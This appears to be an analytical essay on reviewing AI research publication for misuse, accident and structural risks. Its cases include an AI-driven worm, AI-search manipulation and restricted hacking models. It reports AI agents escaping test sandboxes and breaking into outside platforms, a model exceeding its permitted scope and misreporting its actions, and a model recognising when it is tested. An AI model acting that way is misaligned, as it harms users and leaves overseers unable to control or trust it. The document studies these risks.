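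The difficulty of spreading a solution can be just as decisive. If only 80% of targets installed a perfect fix and attackers chose targets at random, 60 of the 300 attacks would still succeed, so publishing the paper would have made things slightly worse.

The team should also compare the forms of release. Suppose publishing the paper alone leads to defences that stop 90% of attacks, leaving 30 that succeed, and that this is better than publishing nothing. Releasing the code too would be better still only if it helped defenders stop about 96% of attacks.

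Real reviewers will not have numbers this precise, and counting misusers can mislead when some do far more harm than others. If the 50 who need no help include a hostile intelligence service, they may do more damage than everyone else together, and a modest defence against them could justify a large increase in petty fraud. The exercise still helps reviewers see which estimate their decision depends on.

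### Why software flaws favour disclosure

Most of the defensive factors support disclosing newly discovered software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Many programs update themselves over the internet, and a repaired website is safe at once. Attackers also have a good chance of finding a flaw independently, because finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Together, these factors make a reasonable case for disclosure once the software's maker has had time to prepare the patch.

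Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with several fields where defence is harder. Research on making a virus offers less defensive benefit if nobody can develop a vaccine against it. Drones can approach an airport or an oil plant from many directions, so its owners cannot simply block their path. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He said that only giving up the master-key system would completely solve the problem. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, partly because he had followed the habits of computer security, where flaws are easier to patch. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, since a blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone build bunkers that better withstand an attack.

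AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. The criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice. This habit is useful and deeply ingrained, and a software update can't remove it. Simply warning society about machine-written text, as some researchers suggested, has drawbacks, because distrusting everything one reads is tiring and people who try may stop believing true information as well.

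Automated detection can partly protect against misuse. The same model that generates fake text may help to recognise it, which is a reason to publish the model. However, attackers can train their systems to evade a detector. Detecting fake voices on the telephone might also require somebody to monitor ordinary calls, and the system would sometimes flag honest callers.

Reasoning from examples, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosing software flaws does. Their conclusion is persuasive for fake voices and text. The comparison with software flaws needs care for AI systems that attack software, because patching one program does not stop such a system from finding and attacking flaws in others.

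### GPT-2 and the arguments for openness

AI researchers readily borrowed the reasoning of computer security in the debate over GPT-2. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019 but held back the trained weights of its larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news stories. It described this staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

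Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then replicated GPT-2 and published their version. They wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, which would make partial publication futile. Gokaslan also criticised OpenAI's delay of several months as too long, since people who find software flaws often wait only about a month to disclose them.

The replication was good evidence that OpenAI could not keep the model from people with graduate training in the field. It was weaker evidence about everyone else, who could not have repeated the work but could download the result once the students published it. In the invented example, the students would be among the 250 people who need only the paper, and by publishing their model they supplied the 400 who need more. The comparison of delays is not very convincing either. A month's delay makes sense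 for software because a patch may be ready by then, but nobody was going to have a fix for fake news within a month.

A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, to study the threat and help people guard against it. The team published the code for building the model, but researchers initially had to email for the larger weights, which the team released openly several months later. Shevlane and Dafoe, who interviewed team member Rowan Zellers, summarise the justification as three familiar claims from computer security: malicious actors would easily build their own model, defenders need to know the attack, and secrecy is a poor form of protection.

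Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he still supported openness, but now argued that the models were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to expose and prevent malicious uses. This second argument depends entirely on what defenders can do with the model, so a reviewer would want evidence of that.

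The evidence from Grover was mixed. The model was useful for detecting fake articles, but when the team used the detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering, which is a reason not to release the detector freely.

Some people also defended releasing GPT-2 by saying that its text was too difficult to steer for a disinformation campaign. That argument was outdated within the year, when both Grover and the Salesforce model could take instructions such as an article's title.

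### Two papers from 2026

Two research teams recently published evidence of a threat but withheld the tools they had used to demonstrate it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype worm that uses a freely available language model to plan its attacks as it copies itself from one machine to another. They tested the worm only on an isolated network, and their paper discusses dual use before the introduction.

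The researchers who built an AI-driven worm did not publish how it organises its reasoning or most of the tools it uses. They also withheld the name of its language model, as Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) reported. Before removing a detail, they considered how much its absence would hinder other researchers' understanding of the threat. They chose not to develop features that would make the worm harder to detect, because they could show the danger was real without such features.

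Only the research team has the worm's code at present. The researchers are working with their university on a process for vetted colleagues to request it, and they plan to publish the test environment openly. Defenders could then test their defences there without attackers getting the worm. Shevlane and Dafoe suggested that researchers could give a release this kind of defensive bias.

Guan and colleagues also sought advice from several university offices and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat before releasing the paper. These conversations shaped how they contained the worm, reviewed the manuscript and decided what to publish. They and the university had to design new procedures for such research. They posted the paper during peer review, so they had made their main decisions about disclosure before any journal or conference had accepted it.

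The case for a public warning is fairly strong under the 2020 method. Earlier evaluations had rated language models small enough to run on a single graphics processor as too weak for this kind of attack, so many defenders probably did not expect it. Co-author Nicolas Papernot said in Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet* that he wanted to push researchers, companies and policymakers to act quickly.

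Mike Wilkes, head of security at the vendor Aikido Security, told TechTarget in *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* that one could comfortably presume someone on the attacking side was already building tools like the worm. That presumption is plausible, but it concerns a few capable people. Withholding the details mainly guards against the larger number who could run a worm but not build one. It cannot hide that the approach works, which may itself encourage a capable group.

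Defenders can slow such a worm by patching promptly and by dividing networks so that one infected machine cannot reach all the others. Neither precaution requires the worm's code, so most defenders lose little when the researchers withhold it. Those who want to build detectors would lose more, which is the best argument for vetted access. Getting the precautions widely adopted is difficult because every organisation has to do the work for itself.

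The study also weakens the old assumption that disclosing software flaws favours defenders. In 2017, the worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused global disruption by exploiting a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. Guan and colleagues' worm used public security advisories to exploit three flaws disclosed after its language model was trained. If attackers can act on an advisory within days while organisations take months to install the patch, publishing the advisory may help attackers first.

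The second paper concerns AI search services, which answer questions in prose and cite web pages. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, found that ordinary posts on public websites can enter those answers. Eight of the ten services they tested cited material about a concept the researchers had made up, within seven days of the material's publication.

The researchers reported their findings and suggested defences to all ten services, and six acknowledged the report. They will not release their templates for writing the posts or other tools that would make manipulation easier. They may release combined measurements after a further review.

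Liu and colleagues give three reasons for publishing despite the risk. Companies already sell this kind of influence. The measurements should help defenders more than manipulators, who can buy the know-how. Without the evidence, outsiders could not judge how serious the problem is.

Liu and colleagues' claim about the market is a claim of counterfactual possession. To support it, they list 13 marketing firms that offer to raise a client's visibility in AI answers or sell closely related services. They also paid one vendor $14 for its cheapest option. The vendor produced 13 posts about an invented research topic, and within an hour one AI search service had cited one of them. This is better evidence than the Grover team's argument that attackers would find it easy to build their own model. But one purchase cannot show how often such campaigns work, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It also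 does not show that a manipulator running a campaign alone would already know which websites each service prefers.

Defence looks more promising here than against the worm, because a few companies run the search services and each can change its own system centrally. The effect of those changes is uncertain. Liu and colleagues did not test their suggestions, and they warn that forcing a service to cite a wider range of websites could spoil its answers to narrow questions that need specialised sources.

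### The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar choice in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, although it was releasing a model rather than a paper. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

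Using such a model takes very little skill. Under the 2020 method, the Goldilocks zone extends down to almost anyone with unrestricted access, so the developer's main precaution is to control that access. OpenAI made the general model widely available but at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to extend that access to more defenders through Daybreak, its programme for approved security users. The general version could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security but would not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

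OpenAI could draw these distinctions because people use Astra through the company's own systems. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a developer who releases a model's weights may lose such controls. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Safeguards on hosted models also have gaps. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The company relies on separate monitoring to catch some of the rest.

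The restrictions also hinder honest users. Anderljung and Hazell call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", and they favour restricting a capability only when other measures are insufficient, the possible harm is high and the restriction can be well targeted. The possible harm from Astra is probably high enough. It is less clear that the restrictions are well targeted, because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. OpenAI expected its safeguards to obstruct legitimate work, including defensive work, more than it wanted them to in the long run.

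This had already happened with earlier models. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that the people responding to a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face had been unable to use the most advanced models. He thought Daybreak's tier for defenders would solve that problem.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* says that OpenAI had by then reported 304 critical findings to the maintainers of the affected software and proposed patches, but notes that outsiders had verified little of this. If the figures are right, OpenAI used the period of restricted access to prepare defences, which is the main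 security reason to stage a release.

### What a misuse-only assessment can and cannot register

A reviewer who considers only misuse has to identify the likely attackers and explain what each form of release would add to their abilities. The reviewer can then choose particular precautions, such as withholding a list of tools or warning ten companies in advance. The same analysis can also support publication when attackers already have the knowledge and defenders do not. Two reviewers who disagree about the AI search paper can at least find out whether they disagree about the market for manipulation or about the defences.

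The line between misuse and acceptable use is less clear than the method makes it seem. Anderljung and Hazell, who also define misuse by intent, admit that which outcomes count as harmful depends on people's values, so they keep to fairly clear cases. A company that pays for flattering posts to influence AI answers is harder to classify, because one reviewer might call this manipulation and another might call it advertising.

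Their definition explicitly excludes accidents and incompetent use. A reviewer who applied it to the worm study would ask whether criminals could steal or rebuild the program, but would have no reason to ask whether the worm might escape from the test network by mistake. The researchers took precautions against an accidental escape anyway. With Astra, OpenAI also guarded against harmful actions the model might take without a malicious user, and kept some training on hold until it had stricter controls. Shevlane and Dafoe sketch how to extend their method to unintended harm, but their basic comparison of attackers and defenders does not include such harm.

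The invented example also leaves out accidents. Suppose 20,000 honest people also download the code, and one in 200 of them causes an accident as serious as an attack. That would add 100 harmful events, twice the number of attacks expected without publication, but no figure in the table would change.

The table would also stay the same if the publication caused harm through many people's reasonable reactions to it. For example, businesses that learn how AI search services choose their sources may all start writing posts meant to be chosen. Even if each post were honest and lawful, the services' answers could get worse for everyone as promotional material crowded out independent sources.

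## Assessing incautious use and unsafe defects

Honest users can also do harm with published research, and a reviewer can assess that risk with many of the same questions used for misuse. In Appendix B of their 2020 paper, Shevlane and Dafoe replace the attackers with people who use a technology negligently, or who care less about its risks than about some other goal. The reviewer still asks whether these people would have gained the knowledge without publication and whether they could apply it. Publication can also help by drawing attention to a danger or leading to a solution.

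An attacker needs enough skill to succeed, but a careless user needs only enough to get the system running. Someone who could have built the system unaided probably knows its weaknesses, so accidents are most likely to come from people who can run it without understanding it. An easy-to-use tool attracts more such people. Withholding code usually makes misuse harder, but it may make accidents more likely if people rebuild the system from the paper and leave out a check that the original team had tested.

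When a technology is defective, Shevlane and Dafoe point out, the technology itself can also be repaired. Other researchers may fix it after publication, or the authors may fix it beforehand. Defending against misuse often requires changes outside the technology, such as teaching staff not to trust a voice on the phone. A delay therefore has a clearer purpose for defects than it had for GPT-2, when nobody knew which defences would be ready by the end of the delay.

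Their example of the Morris worm involves both carelessness and a faulty design. Robert Morris, the graduate student who released it in 1988, had tried to limit its spread by having the worm check whether each computer already had a copy. An administrator could have set a machine to report a copy falsely, so Morris programmed the worm to install itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often it would run this check, and machines filled up with copies until they stopped working. A trial on a few isolated computers would probably have exposed the mistake. A warning would not have helped, because Morris was the only user.

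The text generator that produces racist or sexist sentences is a purer case of a defect, because careful users get such sentences too. They could check all the output before anyone else sees it, but this is hardly possible when the system answers the public in real time. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers could delay publication until they have solved the problem. A team can rarely prove that a generator will never write an offensive sentence, so reviewers who ask for a delay should state in advance which test result would end it.

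### Warnings and repairs

An invented example helps separate the two risks. Suppose 200 organisations adopt a published system. Twenty are careless, and each has a 5% chance of a serious failure within a year. The other 180 take every reasonable precaution, but each still has a 1% chance because the system has a fault. On average, one careless organisation and 1.8 careful ones will have a serious failure that year.

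The team could add a warning that persuades half of the careless organisations to take care, or make a repair that halves both failure rates. The table compares these choices and some variations.

| What the team does | Failures among careless adopters | Failures among careful adopters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the system unchanged | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Adds a warning that halves the number of careless adopters | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
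| Adds a warning that makes every adopter careful | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Repairs the system before release | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Offers the repair just after release, and only careful adopters install it | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Careless organisations fail five times as often as careful ones, but even a perfect warning that made every organisation careful would only reduce failures from 2.8 a year to 2. The remaining two are due to the defect. A repair that cut the failure rates of both groups by just under 30% would prevent as many failures as the perfect warning.

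The repair would keep its advantage even if more adopters were careless. Halving both failure rates always prevents at least as many failures as halving the number of careless users, because careless users who reform still fail at the careful user's rate. The two measures prevent the same number of failures only if careful users never fail. In that case the whole risk comes from incautious use, and a warning is probably better because it takes only a paragraph, while the repair takes months of work.

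The table omits the harm that occurs while organisations wait for a repair. If all 200 would otherwise keep an older system with a 2% failure rate, they will suffer four failures a year, so releasing the faulty system now reduces harm. The same reasoning applies to counterfactual possession in the misuse method. Severity also matters. An expected 2.8 failures may justify delaying a program that calculates drug doses, but not a photo sorter that might put albums in the wrong order.

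### Who will adopt the work

To make such an estimate for a real publication, a reviewer has to find out who is likely to adopt the work and for what. Partnership on AI gives two examples of tools that cause harm outside their original setting: datasets and algorithms that become more biased when people misapply them in a different context, and privacy-sensitive tools whose owners gradually disregard the original safety promises. Authors can help by stating the conditions under which they tested the work. The reviewer can then consider how else people will be tempted to use it. For example, a children's ward might use a model trained on adult patients.

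Incidents at leading AI companies in 2026 give reviewers reason to doubt that expert adopters will be careful. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face while trying to complete their assignment. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both reported a series of incidents in which test versions of their technology accessed other organisations' platforms (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

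OpenAI had another such incident on 20 September, after two months of close attention to the problem. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company was training an agent that was supposed to have no internet access. The agent found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models, and cut off their internet access before resuming training.

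Nobody at these companies wanted to attack an outsider. The agents' behaviour was a defect, and leaving a gap in the network around them was incautious, at least once the July break-in had made the danger obvious. After these incidents, it is unreasonable to assume that users will be careful just because they are experts. Competitive pressure may partly explain the carelessness. The incidents can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because frontier companies run riskier tests than most adopters do and nobody has counted the tests that went well.

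A team's opinion of its own carefulness is weak evidence too, since careless people rarely feel reckless. Rob Bensinger made this point in reply to Krueger, and also thought that debating developers' psychology distracts from the properties of the AI itself. A reviewer will learn more by asking how the test network is set up and who has the authority to stop a run at night.

### What passing a test establishes

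Reviewers also need to know which tests the work has passed and how many times the team ran them, because rare faults are easy to miss. Suppose each run of a test has a 1% chance of exposing the fault in the invented system, the same chance as a year of careful use. A team that ran the test 100 times would have a 37% chance of seeing no failure. It would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

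A staged release has the same weakness. If the team first gave the system to 20 careful organisations for a year, it would have only an 18% chance of learning about the fault from a failure. Releasing in stages is a good way to find frequent faults, and it limits how many people a rare fault can hurt in the meantime, but a first stage without failures is only weak evidence that the system has no rare faults.

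The choice of test matters as much as the number of runs. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in its own simulations that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software or services it relies on.

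Both results may be correct, since the simulations put the models in different situations. But a reviewer who saw only OpenAI's figure would conclude that the company had fixed the fault, and one who saw only the Institute's would conclude that it had got worse. It is therefore worth asking for at least one test designed by someone other than the developer.

### Repair and recall after release

Testing can't find every fault, so a reviewer should ask what the team could do about one discovered after release. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can correct it for every user at once or switch it off, but a team that has published the weights can only offer a corrected version. Users who have trained the old version further would have to repeat that work to benefit from the correction. With published code, a programmer may copy a single faulty function into another project without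 recording where it came from, and the team then has no way of finding that programmer.

Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, indefinitely postponed the release of an open-weight model in the summer of 2025 for further safety checks. He said the company could not take the model back once it was out. OpenAI published the weights that August.

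The Tiny Images dataset is an example of how little a withdrawal can achieve. Researchers at MIT created it in 2006 by collecting about 80 million small pictures from the internet, using nouns from a lexical database as search terms and labels. Some of the nouns were racist or sexist slurs. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane drew attention to them, and the creators took the dataset offline. There were too many pictures, and they were too small, to check reliably by hand, so the creators did not try to repair the dataset. They asked everyone to stop using it and delete their copies.

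They could not enforce this. Other researchers had long since drawn two smaller collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, from the same pictures, and both stayed in common use, which shows how far a dataset can spread before anyone tries to recall it. These collections have their own labels without the slurs, so their continued use did not perpetuate this particular fault.

In December 2023 LAION, a German non-profit organisation, withdrew its dataset LAION-5B, a list of links to billions of captioned images, after researchers at Stanford found that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. It released a cleaned version in August 2024. New projects can use the cleaned list, but developers had already trained image generators on the old one, and cleaning the list does not change those models.

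A reviewer should demand more testing before an irreversible release. The same defect might justify a short note in the documentation of a hosted service but a delay of several months for downloadable weights.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a major model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of defects. It had planned to introduce the model in October in ChatGPT and its programming product Codex. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had confirmed the cancellation. Although the case concerns a commercial model rather than a paper, the company had to make the same kind of decision.

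According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Jain said it also failed at times to report accurately what it had or had not done. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on authorised scope and one on reporting its actions.

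These faults could harm a user who made no mistakes. Someone might tell the model to tidy a folder, read an inaccurate summary of the work, and never learn that the model had changed files elsewhere. A review limited to misuse would have given no reason to stop the release, since no malicious user is involved.

Repairing such a fault is harder than the invented example suggests. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in another respect, being less prone to "model laziness" (stopping before a task is complete), according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. If the two tendencies are linked, a team that corrects one fault may bring back the other. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the decline.

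OpenAI hosts its main models, so it could have released this one and withdrawn it later. But it could not have reversed everything the model did in the meantime, such as sending a message or deleting a customer's only copy of a file. Users also lost fairly little by waiting, because they still had GPT-6 Astra. The case for holding the model back was therefore strong even though recall was possible. Outsiders cannot tell how much weight OpenAI gave to these considerations, or to the public scrutiny it was under that week.

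Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. The 2026 break-ins happened during testing and training, so no check at release could have prevented them. A team that works with agents needs a separate review before it starts experiments.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, and the evidence that it fixed the faults is mixed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes the safety report that OpenAI published with the new model and a smaller one. OpenAI found that both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most evaluations of whether they do what people intend, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, so the fix seems incomplete, although leaving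 out an obstacle may be less serious than misreporting an action.

OpenAI also saw more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being tested. This weakens the other results, because a model that can tell a test from real work may behave better during the test.

OpenAI's answer includes advice to users. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes a developer guide that suggests instructions for the model, including one to check with the user before doing anything irreversible or destructive. Developers who copy this instruction into their products may well prevent accidents. But like the warning in the invented example, it doesn't protect the customers of developers who never read the guide.

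### Whether to leave accidents to users and regulators

There is a reasonable case for leaving accident risks out of publication review. In a Partnership on AI consultation, some researchers said that the later consequences of their work were outside their remit and that they should concentrate on scientific progress. They can point out that a hospital knows its patients better than an algorithm's author does, and that regulators already require safety evidence for many products. All software has faults, so a review board that held back every faulty program would let none be published.

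The law partly supports this division of labour. The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product can still be liable for the product's defects, so it has a reason to test what it takes from researchers.

This works if the company can find the fault. In the invented example, about 197 of the 200 adopters will see no failure in a given year, and the other three may each blame bad luck. Nobody will see a pattern unless somebody collects the reports. An adopter looking for the fault in advance would need hundreds of test runs, and might need the training data to discover its cause. A large manufacturer can afford this, but a school or a small charity usually can't. With a fault like that of GPT-6.1 Astra, users may not even notice a failure, because the model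 describes its own work inaccurately.

Responsibility for products also does not cover models used outside any product. Someone who downloads a model for private use may get it directly from the researchers, with no manufacturer or regulator involved. The researchers may then be the last people with both the knowledge and the means to fix it. Partnership on AI reached a similar view on more general grounds, arguing that researchers remain the leading experts on their own work and cannot wholly separate the harm their tools enable from their professional obligations.

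A better argument for openness is that publication helps other people find faults. Prabhu and Birhane could examine Tiny Images, and the Stanford researchers could examine LAION-5B, because both datasets were public. If MIT and LAION had kept the datasets to themselves and trained models on them, the faults might have stayed hidden. But people used Tiny Images for fourteen years and LAION-5B for nearly two before outsiders forced their withdrawal.

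A team can sometimes get outside scrutiny without a full release by giving a dataset or model to a few independent testers, then publish it once they have had time to report. This takes little extra effort when the testers are willing and the work is already finished. It is less suitable for a small academic group that knows no testers, or for a method so general that nobody can say what a failure would look like.

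The case for leaving accident prevention to others is strongest for code that a competent company will test and build into a regulated product, and weakest for trained models that anyone can download and few can inspect. Reviewers who decide against delaying publication can still ask the authors to publish the failures they saw in their own tests and give an address for reporting new ones. If authors leave a known fault out of the paper, every adopter has to discover it again, and some will do so only when it hurts somebody.

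## Assessing structural effects: proliferation, military instability and unemployment

When a publication does harm through other people's reasonable reactions, a reviewer has no attacker to profile or fault to test for. The best available method is to trace the steps from publication to harm by asking who would read the work, what they could do with it, how others would respond and who would get hurt. Each step needs its own evidence, because a series of plausible steps can still be unlikely as a whole. If there are four independent steps and each has a 70% probability, the probability that all four happen is only about 24%.

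Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest questions that can help a reviewer see how a technology might lead to structural effects. Does it make defensive moves look like offensive ones? Could it spread easily? Does it force a choice between safety and performance, or make a competition look more like winner-takes-all? The answer to several of these would be yes for a method for steering drone swarms, but probably not for a better way to sort product reviews.

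### Proliferation

Published methods reach rivals quickly, and the evidence for this is better than for most claims about structural effects. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. OpenAI, which became one of Google's main competitors, built its first GPT model on that design the following year.

Open-weight models give a rough idea of how long a leader's advantage lasts, since anyone can download them. In *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), the research institute Epoch AI estimated that they were about a year behind the best closed models. In October 2025, it estimated an average lag of about three months. A gap remained in September 2026, when the rating firm Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its index of AI capability, and Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro.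 Index points don't convert directly into months, so this gap can't be compared with Epoch's estimates.

These figures don't show how much of the catching up comes from publication. Developers of open models read papers, but they also hire people from leading companies, train on the output of stronger models, buy more chips and make their own discoveries. A reviewer can be confident that a useful method will spread, but has no measurement of how much one paper speeds that up.

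Whether proliferation causes harm depends on what the new owners do with the technology. Proliferation may be good on balance, for example if it lets small companies compete or lets more hospitals use a diagnostic program. But Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing 1960s research on uranium enrichment would have increased the ability of India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities. They also note that nuclear weapons can deter attacks by exposing the attacker to retaliation. A reviewer who writes "proliferation" on a form should therefore also write down what harm it would cause.

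### Military instability

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the weapons a state could still use after suffering a nuclear attack. Research that improves the collection and analysis of sensor data could weaken deterrence by helping a military track a rival's submarines or mobile missiles. The rival might then believe that its forces could not survive an attack, and in a crisis it might escalate first, before it loses the chance. As *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out, the immediate cause of harm in such a case need not involve AI.

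Most openly published AI papers contribute little to military tracking. The few states that could hunt submarines across an ocean have their own laboratories, and they need sensors, ships and secret data that no AI paper supplies. Experts also disagree about whether tracking could become good enough. When Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation consulted specialists for *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), some thought the required capabilities were very unlikely to be developed.

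The danger would be hard to foresee. Suppose a state keeps four submarines at sea, and a rival must find all four to escape retaliation. If the rival has a 50% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it will find all four about 6% of the time. At 80% per submarine this rises to 41%, and at 90% to 66%. Early papers in this research would look harmless because deterrence would barely change. By the time later papers looked dangerous, most of the work would already be public. If one method could exploit a feature that all the submarines share, the chances would not be independent and the danger could arrive sooner.

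There is better evidence that beliefs about a rival's technology can drive a military build-up. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles in the late 1950s. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States had built more than 1,000 by 1965.

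A paper could have a similar effect if it convinced a government that a rival could track its submarines, even if the method never worked at sea. Credible research could also calm such a fear. The missile race led to more weapons but not to nuclear war, so it supports the claim that such beliefs can cause a build-up but provides little evidence about whether they could cause a first strike.

Many analysts worry that AI will help attackers of computer networks more than defenders, which would add to the pressure on states to break into each other's networks before a crisis begins. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat this as parallel to the nuclear case. An ordinary AI paper is more likely to matter for cyberattacks, though, because an attacker can use published code without a fleet of ships. A reviewer considering a paper on a hacking agent has good reason to ask about escalation between states as well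 as crime.

### Unemployment

If AI makes machines a cheaper substitute for workers, employers may hire fewer people, and those who lose out may not find other work. The drop in hiring is plausible, since companies buy AI products partly to save on labour. Unemployment is much less certain, because cheaper production can also increase demand and create new jobs.

Some of the most striking evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used payroll records to compare workers by age and by their jobs' exposure to AI, meaning how many of the tasks AI could do or help with. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. In an August 2026 update, they put employment in that group 19% below that of its peers. However, they found no widespread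 displacement, so the research gives more reason for concern about beginners than about other workers.

Other causes may explain part of the gap. Technology companies, which employ many young programmers, hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. The Stanford researchers accounted for shocks that affect a whole company. This makes the explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because a company may have reasons unrelated to AI for hiring fewer juniors while keeping experienced staff.

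In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant change in either, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Their data end in 2024, before companies had today's agents. The Danish and American results are also compatible, because an average across people who already have jobs can hide a fall in the hiring of newcomers.

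These studies measure exposure to AI as a whole, including commercial products whose makers keep many methods secret, so none of them isolates the effect of publishing research. To do that, researchers would need to compare similar technologies that became public at different times or in different forms, and then follow the workers affected.

A single paper is also more likely to change when jobs disappear than whether they do. Suppose a technology will displace 100,000 workers in any case, and a paper brings this forward by six months. This does harm if the workers would have used the time to retrain or the government would have used it to prepare, but it also brings forward any benefits of the technology. For most papers, the effect will be far too small to justify a delay. Labour effects matter more to a team about to release a finished tool for one occupation, and the team can at least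 warn the people who work in it.

### How a smaller lead can reduce safety

Publication may also do harm by making a leading developer less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

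A team that succeeds gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s and the laggard stays behind, the laggard can expect a payoff of (1 − e)s. To overtake, the laggard has to reduce its safety level below s − d, so it can expect slightly less than s − d. Overtaking is not worthwhile if s − d ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 minus that level.

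With an enmity of 0.6 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the leader publishes a method that lets the laggard halve the lead to 0.15, the chance of disaster rises to 75%. The table shows how the result varies with enmity.

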